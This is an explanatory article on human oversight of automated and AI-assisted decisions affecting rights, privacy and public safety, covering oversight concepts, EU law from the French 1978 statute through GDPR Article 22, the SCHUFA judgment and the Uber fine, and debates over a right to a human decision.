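# Human oversight of AI decisions that affect human rights, privacy and public safety

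## What human oversight of AI decisions means

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements that let people monitor the system, judge its outputs, and override or stop it. Laws and ethical codes call for it mainly where an output can deprive someone of a right, intrude on their privacy or put people in danger. In Europe, such requirements date back to a French statute of 1978 and are older than most of the technology they now cover. The decisions they cover differ a good deal, as three cases show.

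A welfare agency's software compares a claimant's declared income with tax records, finds a gap and flags the claim as possible fraud. The claimant's ability to pay rent may depend on what happens next, but an official has time to phone and ask about the gap. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) used a similar comparison to pursue overpayments rather than fraud. It often sent debt notices without adequate human review, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

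When a police camera in a shopping street flags a passing face as a likely match with a watchlist, an officer has perhaps a minute before the person walks out of sight. A careful check at the police station comes too late to prevent the first harm because, as the EDPS points out, a suspect released after human assessment has already suffered from the system's mistake.

When a car under automated control must brake for something in the road, there is no time to consult anyone. In 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. A driver who is watching the road may be able to intervene, but everyone else has to contribute to oversight before the journey starts.

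### Automated decisions and decision support

In an automated decision, a system decides something about a person or event without any person taking a real part. In decision support, the system gives a score, flag or recommendation to a person who formally decides. A reviewer is the person who checks the output in an individual case, and an override is a reviewer's decision to depart from that output. A car that brakes by itself makes an automated decision. A fraud flag is decision support if an official then decides the claim, but it is part of an automated decision if the payment stops automatically.

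The line between supporting a decision and making it is less clear in practice than on paper. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement. It arises from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. The EDPS does not class all decision support as automated decision-making, but it advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran on its own and organise oversight to match.

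Human oversight requires meaningful human intervention, which is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. The presence of a person is not enough. For example, an official who sees only a red flag and has forty seconds per file lacks at least the information and the time.

### Where a person can stand

People can enter the process at several points, and the three cases do not leave the same points open.

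| Where the person stands | Benefit claim | Face match | Braking vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each decision | An official signs before any payment stops | An officer confirms the match before anyone makes a stop | Not possible in the time available |
| Monitors and steps in | A supervisor can hold back a suspension before it takes effect | An operator can cancel an alert before it reaches the patrol | A driver can take over in ordinary driving, rarely in an emergency |
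| Hears an appeal afterwards | A tribunal can restore the payment | A court can find the stop unlawful but cannot undo it | An inquiry can assign blame and order changes |
| Decides on use | The agency's leadership adopts or drops the system | The force decides whether to run it, where, and with which watchlist | The manufacturer and the regulator decide whether the function goes on the road |

Policy documents usually describe these positions in terms of a loop. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group, named human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to secure oversight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives the usual meanings: a person in the loop is an active part of the system's operating cycle, a person on the loop supervises and intervenes only when necessary, and a person in command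 determines what the system does at a high level. None of these terms covers appeals, and the Commission's guidelines list redress under accountability, which is a separate requirement from oversight.

The labels human-in-command and human-in-the-loop can be hard to tell apart in practice, as two examples in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) show. The paper describes human-in-command as ultimate authority over a system, and its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial. Its example of human-in-the-loop is a researcher who reviews an AI system's selection of trial participants to confirm it.

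### Gate, switch and the "approve" button

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a sharper distinction, based on whether the process would still produce a decision if the person did nothing, rather than on where the person stands. If it would not, the person's role is constitutive, and the person works as a gate. If the process runs by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result, the role is corrective, and the person works as a switch.

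On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, a level 5 computer acts once a human approves, while a level 6 computer allows a limited time for a veto before acting. Baum and Laux see this single step on the scale as a change of kind. If the official who reviews flagged claimants in the benefits office is off sick for a week, every flagged claimant loses a payment under a veto rule, but none does under an approval rule.

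Corrective roles also differ in timing. A person may watch live and intervene at once, review logs weekly and adjust the system for the future, or set limits in advance. Oversight counts as live if the person can act before the decision takes effect, so it includes a clerk who checks a week's decisions before their release. Emergency braking happens too fast for live oversight, but someone who can adjust the braking sensitivity or trigger distance, and revise it with experience, still exerts corrective influence in advance. An appeal fits these categories less well because it reverses a particular decision that has already taken effect, whereas Baum and Laux's after-the-fact reviewer changes only future decisions.

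Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor an AI system consciously and intervene, and who is in a position to do so, such that AI-related risks fall substantially. Clicking "approve" is not oversight by itself, because a person can do it without exercising any judgement, even if nothing happens until they click. If an official approves every suspension the software proposes, claimants receive the same decisions the software would have made alone, with a slight delay. A supervisor who examines a sound output and approves it unchanged is still overseeing the system, because she would have stopped a bad one.

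*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division between a task layer and an oversight layer. In its example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist who reads the marks and makes the diagnosis belongs to the task layer because she is using the tool to do the job. The senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for declining accuracy belong to the oversight layer. The paper divides the oversight layer into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

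Baum and Laux accept that an official who must approve every case, and who examines each one, can also be an overseer. They regard combining the two roles as a design problem, because someone who runs a process is badly placed to notice its faults. They propose either an independent overseer at a higher level or a system that shows the reviewer where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark. The EDPS uses a broader definition, under which oversight is the active involvement of at least one person in monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and intervening if necessary. An official who examines each case meets this definition. Baum and Laux offer their narrower concept as a proposal, not as an account of what the EU's AI Act itself means. Under either definition, an official who clicks to approve cases without examining them is not exercising oversight.

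### Rights, privacy and public safety

Human rights are entitlements that states owe to people under treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights; EU law uses the term "fundamental rights". A few are absolute, so no aim justifies torture, inhuman or degrading treatment, or slavery. Many others, such as respect for private life, freedom of expression and freedom of assembly, can be limited. A state may interfere with these if it has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and if the interference is proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and not excessive for that aim. Careful review cannot make a breach of an absolute right lawful, but where a right can be limited, a reviewer's judgement about one person's circumstances may decide whether the interference is lawful.

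Privacy covers two rights that people often confuse, though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives each its own article. The right to private life protects a person's home, relationships, communications and identity from intrusion. The right to data protection governs how organisations handle any information about an identifiable person, intimate or not. A camera that records who enters an abortion clinic intrudes on private life even if the operator stores the footage securely and labels it correctly. A wrong salary figure in a benefits file may reveal nothing intimate, but it is still a data protection failure and may harm the person more.

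Authorities use AI to protect the public, for instance to find a wanted person or decide which emergency call gets an ambulance first. AI can also endanger the public when it fails, as in a self-driving car or the control of a power network. Authorities usually cite safety to justify limiting somebody's rights when they use AI for protection, but safety is also the reason for restricting AI that could cause harm. Both kinds of AI can make the same two errors. In a false positive, the system flags something it should not, as when it matches an innocent passer-by to a watchlist or makes a car brake hard for a shadow. In a false negative, it misses something it should have flagged, as when it fails to recognise a wanted man or detect a truck.

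The police camera affects human rights, privacy and public safety. It processes the face of everyone in the street, which engages the rights to data protection and private life. A match can lead to a stop, which affects liberty, and also non-discrimination if the errors fall more heavily on one group. The police use the camera to protect public safety. The officer who accepts or rejects a match therefore decides several questions at once, but she has no say in others, such as whether the police should scan the street at all. The European Commission's guidelines allow for this by listing privacy and technical safety as separate requirements alongside human oversight.

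### From the French law of 1978 to the AI Act

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the legal requirement for human oversight to French legislation that followed a scandal in the 1970s. A news report had revealed that the French government planned to link all the data it held on citizens through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The parliamentary report on the bill pointed to "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned that decisions could lose their humane character. It also warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", while conceding that human decisions can be wrong. At the time, systems that decided about people were still largely a future prospect. The government's first draft covered only courts and public administration, but parliament extended the rule to private bodies.

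The final text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) opens with the principle that computing must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or individual and public liberties. Article 2 barred courts from basing a decision that assesses human conduct on an automated profile of the person, so judges could not use profiling even as decision support. Officials and companies could use it, provided that it was not the sole basis for their decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The government could keep the legal acts behind some public security files unpublished, and a person who asked to see such a file learned only that a member of the new data protection commission had carried out checks. The stricter rule for courts remained in the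 law after the original text changed, and a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale cites it as Article 10.

Few other countries copied the French rule until the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 obliged every member state to adopt one. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example on their creditworthiness or performance at work. Djeffal quotes the European Commission's concern during drafting that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" to which a human decision-maker may give too much weight. The Commission was describing automation bias, which affects decisions in which a person takes part, but Article 15 covered only decisions made without one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022),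 a think tank, authorities scarcely enforced the article, and cases became more common only under its successor.

That successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, addresses such decisions in *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. According to Djeffal, the European Parliament's draft on profiling would also have covered decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing and would have required a human assessment with an explanation. Negotiators dropped the word "predominantly", so the rule keeps the French "sole basis" limit of 1978.

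The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Its fuller duties apply to high-risk systems, which the Act defines by category. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This means there must be a way to intervene and someone able to use it, whereas the GDPR's wording, as Baum and Laux read it, requires only that a person was present in the decision, even if that person approves every output.

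## Why rights, privacy and safety are said to need a human decision

The AI Act requires oversight in order to reduce risk, but many people who want a human decision also have other reasons. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that academic writers and earlier EU policy documents tie oversight to human autonomy, an aim the Act does not state.

The reasons for wanting a human decision matter because they call for different remedies. Compensation from the agency may satisfy a claimant who wants somebody to answer for a mistake, but not one who wants somebody to listen to her. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tested the main reasons and concluded that none of them supports a general right. He was writing about states that use machine learning to allocate benefits and burdens. Because people design every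 such system and choose its data, he defines the right narrowly, as human judgement after the system has classified a particular person.

### Dignity and the unusual case

The argument from dignity starts from Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. On this view, a system that sorts people by score treats them as items of data, so a decision that weighs heavily on someone's life should come from another human being. The French legislators of the 1970s who feared that decisions would lose their humane character held a version of this argument. The principle has legal force in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court in 2006 invalidated a power to shoot down hijacked aircraft, on the ground that the state may not treat people as objects and strip them of their rights. However, humans would have exercised that power, so having a human decide does not guarantee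 that people's dignity is respected.

Huq argues against the idea that human officials treat people with more respect than machines do. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank someone in minutes, air her failings in public and take a dislike to her. An impersonal process can spare her all of that. The law professor Cary Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and expects the public's preference for human decisions to weaken. He cites eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, whose users are apparently more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. Unlike an eBay shopper, though, a defendant who dislikes the process cannot go elsewhere.

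Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the European right has failed to protect dignity or make decisions accurate. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means too, rather than rely only on people in the loop. The dignity argument is then reduced to a complaint about being processed without attention, which a hurried official can do as easily as software can.

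Individual justice is a more concrete concern. Rules and scores use a fixed set of facts, but some cases depend on other facts, so someone must be free to look further. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student has a learning disability or siblings who need care at home. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would have failed the student. Huq cites a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

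Huq has several answers. The law often limits the relevant facts on purpose, so a reviewer may have no lawful use for a moving story. People with weak claims will appeal too, and reviewers cannot reliably tell them from people with strong claims, such as Catherine Taylor. Wealth and education may be better predictors than merit of who appeals. A wrong reversal also harms people, such as the needier family that does not get the housing or the person attacked by a wrongly released defendant. If a system lacks a fact that matters, Huq would add it to the data, which helps everyone in the same position, not only those who complain.

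He supports this with the history of American sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm on paper, were no longer binding, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies also found wider racial gaps.

These answers are more convincing when someone wants an exception to a rule than when the system has made a mistake. The check had wrongly flagged Taylor, and she was not asking for an exception. Even the most rigid rule has to be applied to correct facts. Better data would have helped her only if someone had first found the error, and Huq himself accepts that individual review can help expose faults in a system.

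Huq also makes a concession about blame. Suppose nine in ten claimants with a certain pattern of income have cheated. That figure stays the same whether or not a particular claimant cheated, so a penalty based on it gives her no reason to be honest. Huq thinks this rarely matters in practice because most government uses of machine learning predict future behaviour. However, a fraud flag on a benefit claim concerns what someone has already done.

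### Someone to answer, and reasons to challenge

When a decision harms someone, the victim needs a party who can make amends and be deterred by the threat of consequences. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot make amends or be deterred. Corrêa and colleagues report that several writers, including the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, conclude that people must keep oversight so that somebody bears responsibility. In their medical example, clinicians confirm each diagnosis that an AI system suggests and can be held to account if the patient is harmed. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, warn of "moral outsourcing", in which developers and institutions blame the algorithm for a bad outcome and so escape responsibility.

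The premises support a weaker conclusion than people usually draw. Somebody must answer for the decision, but that could be the agency that adopted the system or the company that built it. A manufacturer can owe compensation for a faulty kettle that no employee inspected. The human reviewer may even be the wrong person to hold responsible, since an organisation can blame her for a system she had no power to change. Eguiluz and colleagues think that overseers without training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they make the result seem more legitimate than it is.

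A related argument is that a state that uses its power against someone owes her reasons she can understand. She can challenge the decision only if she knows those reasons and can respond to somebody able to change the result. A score alone gives her neither, so a person must explain the decision and reconsider it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules that govern whole systems. They model this right on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

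Huq replies that states often act without giving reasons. Police stop people in the street, the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, and legislatures change millions of lives without adequate justification. Judges' thinking is also opaque. He further argues that designers supply the reasons behind an automated system's decisions when they choose its goals and data, and that officials cannot easily rewrite those reasons afterwards to suit a case.

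Those reasons for a policy may explain why an agency compares declared income with tax records, but a claimant who wants to contest a fraud flag has to know which month's figures did not match. The state withholds reasons in other settings, but that does not justify withholding them here. Huq accepts for the sake of argument that officials need sound cause before they take away liberty or benefits, and a person cannot dispute that cause unless someone tells her what it is.

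AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's proposal to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. The aim is to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would read each draft and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The claimant would receive written reasons signed by a human, but the analysis would have come from the software. The referee would also have a practical motive to agree, because disagreeing would trigger an investigation.

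### Irreversible harm, scale and power

The argument for human review is that some harms cannot be undone, so a person must check a system's output before it takes effect. An appeal can restore a lost benefit with arrears, but it cannot give back a month in a cell or a life, and nobody can make strangers forget a medical record they have read online. Pre-trial detention is a clear case. It takes liberty from people whom the law still presumes innocent, as Dhami and van den Brink (2022) note in *A Multi-disciplinary and Comparative Approach to Evaluating Pre-trial Detention Decisions*. The same reasoning lies behind the demand, in a report that the European Parliament adopted in 2021, that people always keep meaningful control over AI-enabled weapons.

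Waiting can do irreversible harm too. A patient may die while a dispatcher double-checks the priority of an ambulance call, and a car that brakes late may kill a pedestrian. A check beforehand also protects people only as far as the reviewer catches mistakes. The argument is therefore strongest where doing nothing is fairly safe, as when an officer lets someone walk past after a doubtful face match, and inconclusive where acting and waiting are equally dangerous.

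The scale of automated decisions is a concern because a faulty system repeats its error in every similar case, while a prejudiced official harms only the people in her own caseload. Eguiluz and colleagues warn that undetected bias can spread injustice across entire populations. This does not mean that a person should review every case, as some people infer. If a system miscalculates the income of seasonal workers and their files go to forty different officials, each official may see two odd cases and think nothing of them. Someone who examines the results as a whole is much more likely to find the pattern. Huq adds that an agency can correct a shared tool centrally but has no comparable way to correct the prejudices of hundreds of staff.

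The last argument is that officials should make these decisions themselves, because coercion is legitimate only if the public can control it through officials who answer to the public. Automation makes it easier to stop, search or penalise more people, and it moves discretion towards whoever has the data and designs the system. Huq has some sympathy with this argument. He accepts that human involvement can slow the state down, and says that if it slowed the spread of lethal drones without seriously harming a war effort, one might plausibly speak of an obligation to keep it. He also sees value in an official having discretion at the end of the process, because lawmakers then cannot fix in advance everything the law will do.

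He doubts that an individual right would do much to redistribute power. Half a century of procedural rights for American defendants suggests to him that the state finds other ways to the same end, and consumers have gained little from being able to refuse consent to data collection. The official who signs a decision is also usually unelected. A parliament that debates the criteria for using a system, and can withdraw it, gives the public more control than thousands of routine signatures. However, officials may refuse to help a government carry out an unjust policy, and software does not provide that check.

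### Could an algorithm treat people better?

All these arguments compare automated decisions with human ones, and the human record is often poor. Mullainathan, an economist, and his co-authors describe an American criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. Judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

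Bail is a good place to test whether software would do better than judges, because the choice between jail and release depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if free. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Records show whether released defendants committed crimes, but nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done, so the algorithm's prediction cannot be checked directly when it would have freed someone whom a judge detained. The researchers therefore used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Because strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, the conduct of people whom lenient judges release gives some evidence about what those jailed by strict judges would have done.

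In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

The figures are upper estimates from a simulation in which the algorithm's ranking determines who goes to jail. In a real court, a judge would see the score and then decide, so the gain would depend on how judges responded to it. Judges may also have aims that the algorithm does not predict. The researchers tried to allow for some of these, such as a special concern about violent crime or racial inequity, but a judge with an unrecorded aim can still look mistaken when she is not. The simulation also cannot determine whether a city should choose less crime or fewer people in jail. That choice depends on how much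 risk the public should bear for the sake of people who have not been convicted.

The result also comes from only one algorithm. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 undisclosed variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

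Huq thinks the wider evidence favours machines for tasks that both humans and machines can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which machine-led decisions could have halved reoffending among released defendants, from 20% to 10%. He also gives a public safety example from Flint, Michigan, which stopped using a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes in 2018 after residents pressed for the change. People took over the decisions and found far fewer defective pipes.

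He still argues that machines should not decide where the data are inadequate, where the question is about cause and effect, or where the decision has an ethical component. For other decisions, he tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. Courts could enforce this right, which would also cover due process, privacy and equality.

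*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) criticises all arguments that start from human flaws for overlooking the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Huq partly answers this criticism by excluding ethical questions, but this may exclude more than he intends. He counts bail as a suitable prediction task, yet predicting a defendant's risk does not settle what level of risk justifies locking someone up. He could answer that a legislature should set that level once, for everybody. The disagreement would then be about whether society can make the moral judgement in advance or has to make it again for each defendant.

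Huq's substitute right would also leave some people without a remedy. He holds that whether Catherine Taylor was wronged depends on whether the system that classified her was flawed, and that an error in her own case does not by itself show that she was. A good system could therefore meet his standard even if one wrong record left a woman without housing. He observes that criminal trials tolerate some wrongful convictions. But the law also lets the convicted person appeal.

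### Do people see human decisions as fairer?

Public opinion is relevant because broad political support has helped justify new human rights in the past, according to Shany (2023), who examines whether the right to a human decision could become one. A practical argument draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, which links the chance to be heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards. Huq notes, however, that other scholars have recently challenged the evidence.

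In courtroom studies, people tend to see human judgment as fairer than AI. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, published in 2025, participants rated judges who relied on their own expertise as fairer and more legitimate than judges who used AI. Black participants gave higher ratings than White and Hispanic participants, which may, according to the study, indicate openness to a tool that limits judges' discretion. The high ratings alone are weak evidence for that, since they could equally reflect more trust in the judges. The literature review in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, also from 2025, describes an experiment in which people thought a human judge procedurally fairer than a robot judge in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. It also describes a survey experiment in which 958 Dutch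 participants rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts' decisions. The two results are compatible because a person can find a process useful and still think it unfair.

Research on schools and universities is mixed as well. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* reports that students lost confidence in an essay grade once they learned that AI had given it, even though they could not reliably tell whether a teacher or AI had done the marking.

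People may want a human decision partly because they want an explanation. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, gave 921 participants short descriptions of hiring decisions and found that explanations made the outcome, the process and the treatment of applicants seem fairer. People can also prefer a human decision without having much faith in human decision-makers. Participants in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) on average considered both hiring and bail to be unfair areas of decision-making.

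On balance, the courtroom evidence favours human judges, but it isn't enough to justify a general right to a human decision. People who read about an imaginary rejection have lost nothing, and a process can seem fair even when it produces worse decisions.

### Which arguments need a person in every case

Most of the seven arguments lead to something other than a reviewer for every file.

| Argument | Does it need a person in every case? | What else could meet it |
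|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Mainly where the decision condemns someone's conduct | Considerate treatment, and a person to speak to on request |
| Individual justice | Where the criteria are open-ended | An appeal to someone who can correct facts and weigh new ones |
| Accountability | No | A body that must answer and pay for errors |
| Reasons and contestation | No | Specific reasons, and an appeal that can change the result |
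| Irreversible harm | Yes, if a check is possible in time and delay is fairly safe | Limits on use, or a default of taking no action |
| Scale | No | Testing and audits of the whole system |
| Democratic authority | For the gravest uses of force | Public control over whether and how the state uses the system |

The need for a person to review a decision before it takes effect depends largely on what happens during an appeal. If a benefits office keeps paying until the appeal is over, a claimant whose income was recorded wrongly loses little by having no reviewer at the start. If payments stop at once, she may lose her home before anyone hears her case, and an appeal months later cannot adequately replace an earlier check. An agency can therefore reduce its need for advance review by continuing payments during appeals. The case for a human decision on fraud is strong even if payments continue,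 because a finding of fraud condemns the claimant's conduct.

When the police camera flags a passer-by, the risk of a wrongful stop justifies having an officer judge whether to approach. The officer's judgement doesn't protect the privacy of everyone else in the street, which depends on the earlier decision to run the camera. A car that must brake within a second leaves no time for a human decision, so the arguments that still apply concern the people who design, test and license the system, and those who pay for the damage when it fails.

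## When the law requires a person to take part

EU law has two main triggers for human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a particular decision when nobody took a real part in making it. The AI Act's oversight duties depend on the system's purpose, so they can apply even if an official signs every decision.

Software can fall under the GDPR but not the AI Act. Suppose the benefits office uses software that compares declared income with tax records by following fixed rules its staff wrote. That software may not count as AI under the AI Act, whose definition covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. If it stops a payment by itself, Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, because the GDPR covers automated processing of personal data however simple the program is.

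### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal position, as when an office ends a person's benefit. Effects that meet the test include loss of income, refusal of credit or insurance, rejection of a job application and exclusion from an important service, according to the National Law Review. Software that only chooses which advert someone sees generally does not meet it, as PPC Land notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

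The word "solely" causes the most trouble. European data protection authorities stated in joint guidelines of 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, although a literal reading of the word would let an organisation escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This is stricter than Baum and Laux's reading of the GDPR, under which a person's presence is enough.

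If all three elements are present, the organisation may go ahead only under one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The rule is stricter for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, where the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A benefits office can rarely use the contract or consent exceptions, so in practice it needs a statute. Claimants have no contract with it, and people who need the money for rent are hardly free to refuse consent.

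An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the safeguards.

The legal effect of human involvement therefore depends on when it happens. Article 22 does not apply if an official takes a real part before the decision is made. Reconsidering the decision afterwards because the claimant objected is a safeguard, but the decision must still fall under one of the exceptions to be lawful. People also need to know that they can ask for a review. According to PPC Land, a survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that almost 40% of residents were unaware of this right.

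The police camera falls under a different law, a 2016 directive that applies in place of the GDPR when police process personal data to prevent or investigate crime. Article 11 of the directive similarly bans purely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides at least a right to human intervention.

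### How the SCHUFA judgment brought scores within the rule

Many organisations buy a score from another company and then make the decision themselves. Both can then deny that Article 22 applies to them. The scoring company can say that it decided nothing, and its customer can say that an employee made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to tell her about the data behind the score and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

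The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly, mainly because a narrow reading would leave a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, the woman could not use the rules on automated decisions to demand that SCHUFA explain the scoring. The lender could not explain it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

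The judgment also settled an older argument about whether Article 22 is a right that people must invoke or a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The Court treated it as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation needs an exception before it starts.

The SCHUFA ruling moves the law closer to the European Parliament's abandoned draft, which would have covered decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing. It is unclear how much closer, because the Court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. A lender that rejects nearly everyone below a certain score plainly draws strongly on the score, but this is less obvious for a lender that also reads bank statements and sometimes lends to people with poor scores.

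The reasoning fits better when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. If a contractor scores benefit claims for fraud and the office routinely suspends those with high scores, there is the same gap as in SCHUFA's case. There is no such gap if the office built the model itself, because it can explain the score. The case then depends mostly on whether its own officials took a real part in the decision.

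Authorities and courts have since applied the rules to other scores. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22, and that in November a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how individual scores were calculated. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

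### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaking Article 22. The case began when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AP handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation.

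The AP's findings cover each element of Article 22. Blocking an account is a decision about the driver. The decision was solely automated. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French authority that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The decision significantly affected drivers because they could not take rides or earn money through the platform while blocked. The AP also found that Uber had committed a separate breach by not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions.

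Uber disputes the decision and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said its policies include human reviews and chances to dispute a suspension. It said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated accounts suspended for fraud without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. It also argued that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

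Uber disputes the facts about permanent deactivations, and if it is right, part of the finding on "solely" fails. Its argument that the fraud suspensions were brief concerns whether their effect was significant. That argument is weaker for drivers who live on each week's fares, though the effect of an hour's suspension might not be significant enough. The chance to dispute a suspension does not help Uber with "solely", because it comes after the driver has stopped earning. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, made the same point about timing: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

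The figure of 126 drivers is relevant to the size of the fine, but it covers only one year and one ground for deactivation. It leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud.

In *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve draws the milder lesson that a human should remain available when people feel that automation has treated them unfairly. That is good advice for a company with a valid exception, but a company without one needs a person to take part before it closes an account.

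The fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and the decision is not final. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. The AP says that Uber has since stopped the practice.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them.

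The most important change concerned the contract exception. At present, an automated decision must be "necessary" for the contract, which is hard for an organisation to show if an employee could make the decision just as well. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's explanation that a human's ability to make the decision would not prevent the organisation from automating it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive one.

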